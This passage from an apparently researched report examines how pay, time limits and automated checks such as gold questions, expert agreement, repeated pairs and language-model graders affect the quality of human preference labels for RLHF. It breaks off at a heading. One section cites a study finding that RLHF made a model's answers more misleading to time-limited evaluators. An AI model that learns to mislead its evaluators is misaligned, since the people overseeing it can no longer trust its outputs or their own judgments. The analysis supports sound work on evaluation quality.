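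Other crowd-work studies also find that pay matters, but they do not agree that more is better. In *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave Mechanical Turk workers a standard IQ questionnaire and found that performance did not simply rise with pay. In *You Get What You Pay For*, Robertson and Yoon found that the level and structure of pay substantially affected effort and attention. In the experiment closest to the platforms' problem, *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared volunteers with workers on different payment schemes and found that a buyer could use pay to trade quality for speed.

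These experiments show that the form of pay can change the quality of crowd work, but they don't measure how large the effect is on preference labels. Most used short tasks with right answers, and the workers didn't risk losing a long-term account with a single client. There seems to be no published experiment that randomly varied pay or time limits while annotators compared model outputs, though a large platform could run one in a few days.

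### Timers, waiting and unpaid training

AWU-CWA, a union that organizes Google's staff and contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, conducted the fullest survey of US data workers. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. They told respondents to the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* that one aim was to support organizations "working to build worker power." People with grievances were probably more likely to see the survey and answer it, so its percentages describe the respondents, not the whole workforce. Some respondents were content moderators and search raters, who don't produce preference labels.

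Of these workers, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task. More than half of that group felt that the times were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping lets a worker avoid submitting a rushed label, but it also moves the slowest tasks toward annotators who are more willing to rush them.

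In the interviews, workers describe losing pay because of time limits. A worker at Telus, a vendor whose raters review content for Google, said that a video could last three hours while the task allowed five minutes, and that anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. A former Outlier worker had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On another Outlier project, workers had two hours to make an AI model misbehave and were paid nothing if they failed. Because success depended partly on the model, careful work could easily go unpaid. A manager warned raters on Google projects, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job."

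According to AlgorithmWatch's interviews, a worker who needs more time on some Outlier projects can abandon the task and forgo further pay, or continue at a reduced rate. If the overtime also runs out, the worker gets nothing for the task. One teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one, could not identify the other, and faced no pay when time ran out. An annotator in that position has a strong reason to submit anything the system will accept.

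Unpaid time lowers the return on careful work further. In the survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. Median pay was $15 an hour, and the median paid week was 29 hours. Someone at both medians who also waited eight hours a week without pay would average about $11.76 an hour over all 37 hours. Waiting may leave people with fewer paid hours in which to earn what they need for bills, though it does not by itself make a shortcut more profitable.

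Unpaid training is also common, and it gives annotators a reason to skim the instructions. Over a quarter of respondents, and 56% of the independent contractors among them, received no pay for training. John, a British Outlier worker who spoke to AlgorithmWatch, did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months, which cut his effective hourly rate from $15 to $11.25. He also spent two hours preparing for a project that never started.

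AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% of workers regularly receive tasks they lack adequate training for. That figure includes people who said it happened about once a month. Only 46% said it happened at least weekly, but that is still high for work that depends on applying a developer's instructions consistently.

### The Gemini raters

The Guardian reported in September 2025 on people who rate Google's AI products through GlobalLogic. One rater's time limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words, sometimes more, and she had begun to doubt the quality of her own work. Google said that such ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models.

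An adult can read 500 words in two or three minutes, so the shorter limit left plenty of time to read. But it halved the time for everything else, which is mostly spent checking facts. A rater short of time can still judge tone and layout reliably but may have to guess whether a date or dosage is correct.

Even if Google uses the ratings only for evaluation, rushed ratings could mislead the company about which version of Gemini is better. However, the 30-to-15 figure comes from one worker's account, and GlobalLogic is only one of Google's contractors. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

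As early as 2023, workers who reviewed answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. In one example from Google's training documents, workers had to assess the dosage Bard recommended for a blood pressure drug. For some answers, the guidelines called for a grade based on current knowledge or a quick web search and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

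A worker who graded answers by impression was following Google's instruction, not being careless. But someone could later mistake these grades for evidence that the answers were accurate.

### What annotators notice when they hurry

Annotators can see a response's length and formatting at a glance and judge its fluency and tone from a few sentences. Checking whether a confident claim is true can take much longer, because they may need to search for a source, work through a calculation or run code. When time is short, annotators are likely to skip these slower checks and base their labels on length, formatting, fluency and confidence.

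Several studies confirm that these features influence human judgments. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo (2024) varied the assertiveness of model outputs and found that it skewed how often annotators perceived factual errors. They also found that overall preference scores underweighted factual accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji (2023) wrote deliberately flawed answers, and evaluators rated those with factual errors more favorably than those that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

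Some of the evidence on length and formatting comes from unpaid users. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Arena's analysis of its visitors' votes, found that length influenced votes more than any other style feature. Formatting such as headings and lists had a smaller effect. Some of the preference for length may be sensible, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

These studies show that people respond to surface features even without a platform's timer. Haste probably makes this worse, but none of the studies compared hurried annotators with unhurried ones, so the size of the increase is unknown.

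*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes closer to working conditions on a platform. The researchers gave evaluators three minutes to judge each answer to a set of questions, and compared answers from a model before and after RLHF. Evaluators used the full three minutes in both cases, but 71% made more errors on the post-RLHF answers when the reward was specific to the task, and 76% did when it was more general. In a separate test with computer programs, 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF.

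So the extra errors arose because RLHF had made the model's answers harder to judge correctly in the same three minutes, not because evaluators spent less time. A time limit that was adequate for an older model may therefore be too short for its successor, even with the same questions and annotators. But the experiment had no group with unlimited time, so it can't show how many of the errors a longer limit would have prevented.

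### When fast answers are good ones

Annotators can work quickly without being careless. An expert may see within a minute that one answer rests on a false premise, while a novice may read both answers twice and still choose the wrong one. Ho and colleagues tested whether time spent was related to quality in four kinds of crowd work and found the relationship in only two.

| Task | Time spent and quality | Effect of a $1 bonus for good work |
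|---|---|---|
| Proofreading an article | 0.42 more typos found per extra minute | 1.3 more typos found |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | Better results than under any fixed payment |
| Transcribing handwriting | No significant relationship | No significant effect overall |
| Transcribing accented speech | No significant relationship | No significant effect |

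The handwriting was mostly easy, and workers without a bonus already averaged 95.2% accuracy. The speech was hard, and accuracy averaged 75.4%. Neither money nor time helped, presumably because workers who could not make out a word gained little from listening longer. Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive when extra effort improves the result, and they conclude that bonuses for quality can help only on such tasks. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not assign workers different amounts of time.

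Preference comparisons probably include some tasks where extra time improves quality and others where it makes little difference. Checking a drug dosage resembles proofreading, because another few minutes can reveal the error. Choosing the funnier of two limericks may be more like transcription. A longer timer will not help much if the annotator lacks the expertise to follow either of two proofs. Ho and colleagues suggest that buyers run a small pilot at fixed pay and plot time against quality before they design incentives. A developer could run separate pilots for code, medicine and creative writing, but would need a measure of quality that does not rely on a single correct answer.

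Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that quick comparisons can be good. Their annotators gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise comparisons on legal documents in a little over 242 hours, or just under five minutes per judgment. Rubric scores took more than twice as long as comparisons, so the average comparison must have taken about three minutes or less. That is as quick as the shortcut in the $2 example, yet the comparisons clearly beat the rubric scores.

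The conditions were favorable, though. The comparisons covered every pair among the same three documents, so an annotator who judged all the pairs had less to read after the first one. The documents also differed in quality by design, and the researchers excluded 56 records of more than 30 minutes from the time calculation. The lawyers worked pro bono, so they had no piece-rate earnings to maximize and could read for longer when a pair needed it.

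## Automated quality checks and the bonuses tied to them

Besides monitoring annotators as they work, a platform can test a sample of their finished labels. It can mix in questions whose answers it already knows, compare the annotator's labels with an expert's, show the same pair of outputs twice, or have a language model grade the work. Software can then use the scores to issue warnings, pay bonuses or remove annotators. Platforms publish little about how well these checks work. Most of the evidence comes from theory and from simulations based on preference datasets, along with a few small experiments in which people compared or rated model outputs.

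### Gold questions

Gold questions are test items that a platform hides among an annotator's ordinary tasks. The platform counts how many of the annotator's answers match the ones it expects, but many preference pairs have no clear winner. Liu and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer in which two responses on the history of the bed cover almost the same ground, from simple sleeping platforms to modern adjustable beds. A platform that used this pair as a gold question would mostly be testing whether annotators share its taste.

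*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by some of the same researchers (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), proposes two rules for choosing better gold questions. The answer should be close to certain, and the question should look like ordinary work so that annotators can't save their effort for the test. A reward model estimates the probability that people prefer response A in each unlabeled pair, and software keeps the pairs with probabilities furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove bad choices. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, partly because annotators can more easily defeat a small set.

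They tested the idea on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model matched more than 90% of the recorded preferences in the tenth of pairs where its predictions were most certain. Pairs chosen this way therefore usually have an answer that most people accept.

Automated quality checks that use a reward model test only whether an annotator agrees with that model. If the model scores a fluent answer with a wrong drug dosage far above the alternative, a pharmacist who notices the error and chooses the other answer will fail the check. Expert screening would catch some of these cases, but only where the expert knows as much as the pharmacist.

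The selection method also conflicts with the second rule. The most lopsided pairs in a dataset may have the same format as the rest, but annotators can judge them with much less reading. An annotator can get all of them right and still guess on the hard pairs.

### Agreement with an expert

An expert can instead relabel a random sample of the annotator's work, including the hard pairs, and the platform then counts how often the two labels match. But two careful people often disagree, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the annotator made a mistake.

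Suppose 80% of careful people prefer response A. If the annotator and the expert both judge carefully, both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time, so they match in 68% of cases. An annotator who flips a coin matches the expert in 50% of cases. Judging carefully instead of guessing therefore raises the annotator's score by only 18 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues generalize this calculation. For each pair, let p be the probability that the annotator prefers A when judging carefully, and let pₑ be the same probability for the expert. Then define:

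c = 4 × (p − 1/2) × (pₑ − 1/2)

In the 80% case, c is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.36. If c̄ is the average of c over all the pairs and η is the annotator's commitment share, the probability of a match is:

(1 + c̄η)/2

The value of c̄ is 1 when every pair has an obvious winner and near 0 when most are close calls. Pairs on which the annotator and the expert tend to pick different winners lower it further.

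A company might want annotators to judge 95% of items carefully and penalize those who manage only 80%, levels that Liu and colleagues use as an illustration. If c̄ is 0.2, the more careful annotator (η = 0.95) will match the expert 59.5% of the time and the less careful one (η = 0.8) will match 58% of the time. Because these rates differ by only 1.5 points, the company needs about 9,200 checked labels per annotator to limit the risk of passing the less careful one to 5% and the risk of failing the more careful one to 10%. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to relabel all of them for about nine weeks.

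The value of 0.2 is invented but realistic for at least one well-known dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, to judge pairs from that dataset, and their judgments matched the recorded labels 56.1% of the time. When Anthropic built the dataset, its researchers agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time. If everyone was careful, these rates imply c̄ values of about 0.12 and 0.26. Carelessness also lowers agreement, so the true values may be higher.

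Liu and colleagues' own estimates for real datasets are much lower than 9,200. They find that a company would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator to reduce the errors to a reasonable level on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and far fewer on Skywork, a curated dataset in which most pairs have a clear winner.

These figures are best cases. They assume a tester who knows exactly what share of careful people would choose each response and can therefore give more weight to the revealing pairs. A real expert offers only one opinion per pair. The figures also compare careless annotators with one who is careful on every item, which makes the difference easier to detect. No annotators took part; the researchers took the probabilities from reward models and dataset scores. Even in these best cases, a few hundred checks per annotator per week would be expensive. Liu and colleagues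 point out that a company with that budget could hire the experts to do the labeling, but would then have to decide how to check the experts' work.

Scores based on agreement with an expert can also fail to distinguish unusual taste from carelessness. A fully careful annotator whose preferences are further from the expert's, with a c̄ of 0.16, matches the expert 58% of the time. The annotator with η = 0.8 and c̄ = 0.2 has the same match rate, so extra checks cannot tell them apart. A platform that acts on the score may therefore remove people whose honest views differ from the expert's.

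Some apparent disagreement between annotators comes from forcing them to choose a better response. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which external annotators and highly trained internal ones judged 209 pairs of responses and could call the two equal. The external annotators gave the same verdict as the internal ones 70% of the time and chose the opposite response only 4.5% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether either response was better. Without the option of a tie, annotators would have had to guess in many of those cases, and some of the guesses would have counted against them.

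### Showing the same pair twice

A self-consistency check shows an annotator the same pair again later and compares the two answers. It requires no expert or correct answer, and people with unusual tastes can pass it. Liu and colleagues recommend it for preference data.

If the annotator flips a coin, the two answers match half the time. If the annotator judges carefully, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ measures a careful person's own wavering. With δ = 0.1, for example, a careful annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time. Over all items, the probability of a match is:

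(1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

In the same invented case, with δ = 0.1, the annotator with η = 0.95 repeats 92.75% of answers and the one with η = 0.8 repeats 86%. The company can tell them apart with about 180 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 163, about one-fiftieth of the checks it would need with the expert. It needs fewer because the gap between the scores is 4.5 times wider and scores close to 100% vary less by chance.

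The method works better than expert agreement whenever 1 − δ is greater than c̄. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small but did not measure it. They use 0.02 in their main calculations on pay and try values up to 0.20.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that it can be much larger. People compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, with one answer in each pair drawing on stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

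If all of those judgments were careful, δ was 0.64. The company would then need about 2,650 repeated pairs instead of 180, which is still fewer than the expert check requires when c̄ is 0.2. Ten people are too few for a firm estimate. Some may have been careless, and because participants could also answer "about the same," a change from a slight preference to a tie counted as inconsistency. But they were judging answers to their own questions, about which people may have unusually stable opinions.

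A platform could reduce δ by repeating only pairs on which the annotator expressed a strong preference. But as with gold questions, it would then learn little about close calls.

Inconsistency may have causes other than low effort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied datasets in which people rated outputs or prompts on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, ratings of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to the annotator having no real preference and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. Inconsistency persisted even among annotators who passed attention checks and performed consistently on unambiguous items.

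If this is right, a platform that rewards consistency will penalize some people for having no settled opinion about a greeting. Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the results. In one of the datasets, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Excluding the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

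Self-consistency checks also fail to detect a misunderstanding that an annotator applies consistently. If a developer uses "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive and an annotator takes it to mean informative, the annotator can judge every pair by the wrong standard and still pass the check. An expert check or a well-chosen gold question could catch this.

### Grading by a language model

A platform can also ask a language model which response is better and count how often the annotator agrees. The model takes the expert's place, so the formula for expert checks still applies. Lambert estimates that an AI comparison costs less than a cent, so 9,200 checks would cost under $92. The platform would still have to wait for the annotator to produce 9,200 labels, and the model's biases would still affect the checks.

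*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also tested how well automatic graders predict people's choices. On pairs where users had a clear preference, a language model with access to their stored information predicted it only 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. If those users were careful, 59.6% corresponds to a c̄ of about 0.19, almost as low as in the invented case. The graders also chose personalized responses substantially more often than users did, so an annotator who found the personal details intrusive would repeatedly lose marks for that judgment.

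The researchers trained a reward model on other users' judgments and it reached 72.8%, so graders can improve when they learn from the right people's judgments. Preferences about personalization also vary unusually widely from person to person. A grader should do much better on pairs where one answer contains a checkable error.

Even a grader that agrees with experts fairly well may score annotators differently than experts would. In the test of 209 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the internal experts 64% of the time but with the external annotators only 44% of the time. The experts agreed with those annotators 70% of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a platform would need to make the same three-way comparison with a newer one before using its grades to decide anyone's pay.

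The order of the steps matters too, because a grader that sees the annotator's label before choosing may go along with it. Wu tested 15 language models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. When he explicitly pressured them to change a preference, the 13 models with clean results changed it at a median rate of 91.4%. Asking a model to review a label involves much less pressure, but a platform can avoid the problem by recording the grader's choice before showing it the label.

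Annotators may also adjust to the grader. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw labels that a language model had suggested for subjective tasks. These annotators worked no faster, but they reported more confidence and their labels moved strongly toward the model's. The models appeared much more accurate when scored against these labels than against labels from unassisted annotators.

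The experiment did not pay people to agree with the model. A bonus for agreement would give annotators another reason to agree, at least where they can work out which answers the grader will score highly. The developer would then be paying human rates for something close to the feedback the model would have produced itself, while the platform's quality scores rose.

### Shortcuts that pass

Liu and colleagues' formulas treat careless labels as coin flips. Repeated pairs make random answers easy to detect because an annotator who answers at random has no reason to give the same answer twice. But an annotator who always picks the longer response will score 100% on repeated pairs without reading anything.

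A realistic annotator might take shortcuts only on hard pairs, where shortcuts save the most time. In an invented batch of 100 pairs, 60 are clear and 40 are hard. On the clear pairs, 95% of careful people prefer the same response. On the hard pairs, only 60% do, and the preferred response is the longer one half the time. A careful annotator who sees a pair again gives the same answer 95% of the time. The gold questions come from the clear pairs. The language-model grader behaves like a careful expert on the clear pairs but picks the longer response in 70% of the hard ones, whatever its quality.

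| Annotator | Gold questions | Expert agreement | Self-consistency | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful on every pair | 95% | 75% | 95% | 74% |
| Careful on clear pairs, flips a coin on hard ones | 95% | 74% | 77% | 74% |
| Careful on clear pairs, picks the longer response on hard ones | 95% | 74% | 97% | 82% |

The second and third annotators both have a commitment share of 0.6. Gold questions don't distinguish either of them from the careful annotator, and expert agreement barely does. The repeated pairs reveal the coin flips but give the annotator who uses the length shortcut the best score of the three. The grader also scores that annotator highest, because it has the same bias.

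Combining the checks doesn't help much in this example. The third annotator passes the gold questions, scores within a point of the careful annotator on expert agreement, and comes first on the other two checks. Swapping the positions of the responses when a pair reappears would catch someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who picks the longer response.

Carelessness on hard pairs may also do the most damage. Wu trained reward models after reversing 30% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset. The smaller of his two models changed its preference on 23% of pairs when he reversed the labels on the easiest pairs, and on 40% when he reversed those on the hardest, close to the 44% from reversing half of all labels at random. This suggests that gold questions concentrate on the pairs where mistakes matter least, although reversing labels corrupts the data more than guessing would,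 since a guess is right half the time.

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not solve this problem, because people can give convincing reasons for choices they did not make. In Wu's experiment on Prolific, participants chose a response and then wrote a justification on a separate page. On 200 trials, that page showed them the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the time. Their explanations on those trials were as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that an annotator considered both responses.

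### Turning scores into bonuses

Liu and colleagues compare two ways of paying annotators for good scores. With a pass-or-fail bonus, the annotator receives base pay, plus a fixed sum if enough of the checked items pass. With a linear bonus, pay rises steadily with the share that pass.

They compare both with an ideal in which the company can observe η directly and pay for the level it wants. The ideal level need not be 1. In their numerical example it is about 0.94, because beyond that point the burden of extra care on the annotator outweighs its benefit to the company.

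Apart from constants, the company's shortfall from the ideal is:

Pass-or-fail bonus: 1/√(I × n × log n)

Linear bonus: 1/(I × n)

I is the amount of information about η in a single check:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

Here c is c̄ for the expert check and 1 − δ for repeated pairs. In the invented case, at η = 0.95, I is about 0.04 for the expert check and 3.0 for self-consistency. A better check therefore improves both kinds of bonus. Raising the number of checks from 100 to 10,000 cuts the shortfall by a factor of 100 under a linear bonus but by a factor of only about 14 under a pass-or-fail one. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other payment rule can improve on the 1/n rate.

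The pass-or-fail bonus does worse because annotators adjust their effort to the pass mark. A little more care greatly improves the chance of a bonus for annotators close to the mark but adds almost nothing for those well above it, so they take less care to save effort.

In the earlier case, an annotator with η = 0.95 has about a 90% chance of reaching 163 matches out of 180. If the company quadruples the checks to 720 and raises the pass mark in proportion, to 652, the share of matches varies less by chance, and an annotator satisfied with a 90% chance of passing needs an η of only about 0.93. With still more checks, the required η falls toward 0.90. To keep annotators at 0.95, the company would have to raise the pass mark more than proportionally as it adds checks.

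As the number of checks, n, grows, annotators lower their effort closer to the bonus threshold, so their risk of narrowly missing the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If they kept their effort fixed, the risk would fall exponentially. Annotators dislike this risk, so the company has to pay them more to accept it.

A linear bonus has no pass mark to aim for. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that it gives the company less control over annotators' effort, while a pass mark can enforce a minimum. A company that needs every annotator to reach a certain standard may reasonably prefer the pass mark despite the slower rate.

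Neither bonus works well with a weak check. Suppose raising η by 0.1 takes an annotator $10 worth of effort. With c̄ = 0.2, the extra care raises the expected match rate with the expert by only one percentage point, so a linear bonus has to pay $10 per point. In a sample of 100 labels, luck typically moves the score by about five points, which moves the bonus by $50. With repeated pairs and δ = 0.1, the same care raises the score by 4.5 points. Each point then needs to be worth only $2.22, and luck typically moves the bonus by about $6.

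In theory, annotators who care only about average earnings would not mind these swings, and a linear bonus would reach the ideal even with a single check. The swings probably do matter to someone who relies on the work to pay rent. To respond as the theory predicts, annotators must also understand how effort affects their score, which is hard when a platform's metrics are unclear.

The shortcut problem is more serious because a payment rule can be efficient and still reward the wrong behavior. In the table above, the annotator who picks longer responses would earn a larger linear bonus for self-consistency than the careful annotator, and would also finish sooner.

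### An experiment with gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested gold questions with a real bonus on 90 people from Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who answered both correctly received a bonus worth half the base payment.

For 45 of the annotators, the gold questions were realistic, meaning ordinary pairs for which a reward model gave the expected answer a probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a line added to the prompt telling them which response to select. Surveys often use such instructions to catch people who aren't reading. The researchers then measured everyone's accuracy on the seven remaining pairs, using the dataset's labels as the correct answers.

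| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that realistic questions are better at identifying good annotators. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to show it. The gaps differ by 4.1 points, less than a third of one question out of seven. With 45 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is at least five points, so chance could easily have produced it. The 11.1-point gap is harder to explain by chance and gives modest evidence that people who miss realistic gold questions also make more mistakes on other clear pairs.

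The other seven pairs were fairly clear, because the researchers kept only those for which a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 0.9. The experiment therefore did not measure effort on hard pairs. It also had no group without a bonus, so it cannot show whether gold questions made anyone more careful or only identified people who were already careful.

The instructed questions had another flaw. In one, a user wanted to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and the added line told annotators to select the response that explained how. Annotators lost the bonus if they read that line as part of the user's request and followed the researchers' instruction to choose the safer response.

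## Spam, undisclosed AI use and paying for truthful answers

Some annotators answer at random, some give whatever answer they expect the platform to reward, some let a chatbot do the task, and some work through another person's account. A check that catches one kind of cheating often misses another. The evidence about cheating on annotation platforms comes from journalists, workers and leaked documents. Researchers have measured chatbot use more directly, but only in surveys and other crowd work. Nobody has published how many preference labels come from any of these behaviors. Most of the support for peer prediction, which pays people for honest answers when nobody knows the correct ones, is theoretical.

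| Behavior | What encourages it | Trace in preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at random | Pay per task, with few removals | Different answers when a pair reappears; about half of gold questions wrong |
| Giving the answer the checker seems to want | Bonuses and removals based on agreement | High scores and unusually little disagreement |
| Letting a chatbot choose | Tight time limits and long written tasks | Labels that match the chatbot's choices, and those of other people who use it |
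| Working through another person's account | Pay that depends on country; entry rules about location or credentials | Often none in the labels, but a false record of who produced them |

### Random answers

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a 2025 Inc. magazine report on internal documents from Bulba Experts, a program in which Scale AI produced training data for Google. The program was supposed to employ specialists, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager said that nobody verified contributors' degrees and that Scale once moved 800 spammers into a single team. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some whom Scale caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

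Scale disputed the story, telling Inc. that the documents showed safeguards that removed spam before customers received the data. Neither side gave a figure for how much spam reached Google.

Much of this spam was written text, and anyone who reads gibberish can recognize it. Random preference labels are much harder to spot.

Scale's response was also crude. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. A rule like this removes careful annotators along with careless ones, and it gives both a reason to look for an account registered in another country.

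### Answering for the checker

Some annotators read both responses carefully and still report something other than their own judgment. Suppose an annotator prefers response B but expects 80% of colleagues to prefer A. If the platform pays a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, the annotator can expect to earn it 20% of the time by answering honestly and 80% of the time by reporting A. If the annotator reports A, the dataset shows less disagreement than there is, and the annotator's quality score goes up.

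Annotators can also save their effort for gold questions, the items that the platform will score. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, showed how a group of workers could find these questions. Each worker installs a browser extension that converts every question into a short code, with similar questions getting similar codes. The extension sends the codes to a shared server, which counts them. Gold questions turn up more often than ordinary ones because a platform has few of them and shows them to many people. Once the server has enough data, the extension highlights the likely gold questions.

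In one model, a job had 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones, and three workers answered each ordinary question. After 50 workers had used the extension, it could recognize a gold question more than 99.9% of the time, even if each had completed only one page of ten tasks.

Checco and colleagues then simulated the attack on the logs of two real jobs, in which workers classified sentences from political texts. The larger log held 76,183 judgments by 230 workers, and 4.3% of its questions were gold. Once the server had gathered some initial data, workers could skip about half of the questions on each page. Their accuracy on gold questions fell by about 4% but stayed above the 70% they needed to keep working. Under some conditions in the smaller job, they could finish in a fifth of the original time.

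That simulation's result depends heavily on its assumptions that every worker joined in and answered only the highlighted questions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020), the same researchers calculated that workers would save almost no time if only 10% of them took part. They also ran live experiments with 244 workers, who sorted product reviews. Workers who could see which questions were gold spent longer on those but didn't neglect the others, and overall accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. The researchers suggest that removing the hidden test may have reduced stress. However, the workers knew that the people who set the task had also supplied the tool, so they had an obvious reason to behave well.

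Gold questions are easier to find in preference labeling if the platform collects only one label per pair. Any pair that two annotators have both seen is then probably a test, and annotators could find such pairs by comparing screenshots in a chat group. Comparing screenshots doesn't expose a self-consistency check, which shows the same person a pair twice, though that person may remember it.

A larger gold set is the obvious defense, but Checco and colleagues estimated that raising the gold share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add about 54% to the cost of the job. They were more hopeful about keeping the same workers for longer, because a few experienced workers expose fewer gold questions than a stream of new workers who each take an entry test.

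### Letting a chatbot do the work

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said it happened "all the time" among a group of thousands. Another, who had used AI and received a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work, said they needed "a little boost" in a job that gave them no joy. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it.

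These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how large it is. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) published the first widely cited estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts, then used keystroke records and a classifier to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarizing is a task that chatbots do well and people find tedious, and the researchers warned that the figure might not apply to other work.

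Later studies confirm that the choice of platform matters. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those that ran after 2022. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants of using a chatbot, but could not confirm who had used one. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few organized groups may account for much of the difference.

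The best measurement so far is much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched them with records of their work on Prolific. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100, or 1%. The rate did not detectably rise over that period. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, 21 people accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

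This 1% contradicts the earlier figures less than it seems to, because Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions across more than 127,000 studies, while the earlier researchers counted people in a single task. The 1% may also be too low, because three-quarters of the workers regularly used other chatbots whose histories Sehgal's team did not collect.

The rate could easily be higher in annotation work. In the same study, workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, and a lot of expert annotation fits that description. Workers also used it for much more than essays. In more than half of the cases, ChatGPT supplied an answer from a limited set of options or values, such as a choice or a rating. In a similar share, it supplied an attitude, preference, evaluation or other answer that should have come from the person.

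Workers on Prolific faced almost no penalty for using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones. For 60 of the assisted submissions, the instructions had explicitly banned AI and a payment decision was on record, and the worker was paid every time. The contractors in Cox's report risked dismissal, which may deter some people from using AI but also gives those who continue a reason to hide it.

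Chatbot answers resemble one another more than human answers do. On a question about how drone operators should handle personal data, Xu and Malkin found an average similarity of 0.535 among the suspected chatbot answers and 0.347 among the others, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. When they asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, most often Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist, and they more often chose a relative, a friend or a performer.

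Speed was a poor indicator of chatbot use. Suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. A platform that looks for cheating only among its fastest workers could miss those who use chatbots.

### Detecting AI text

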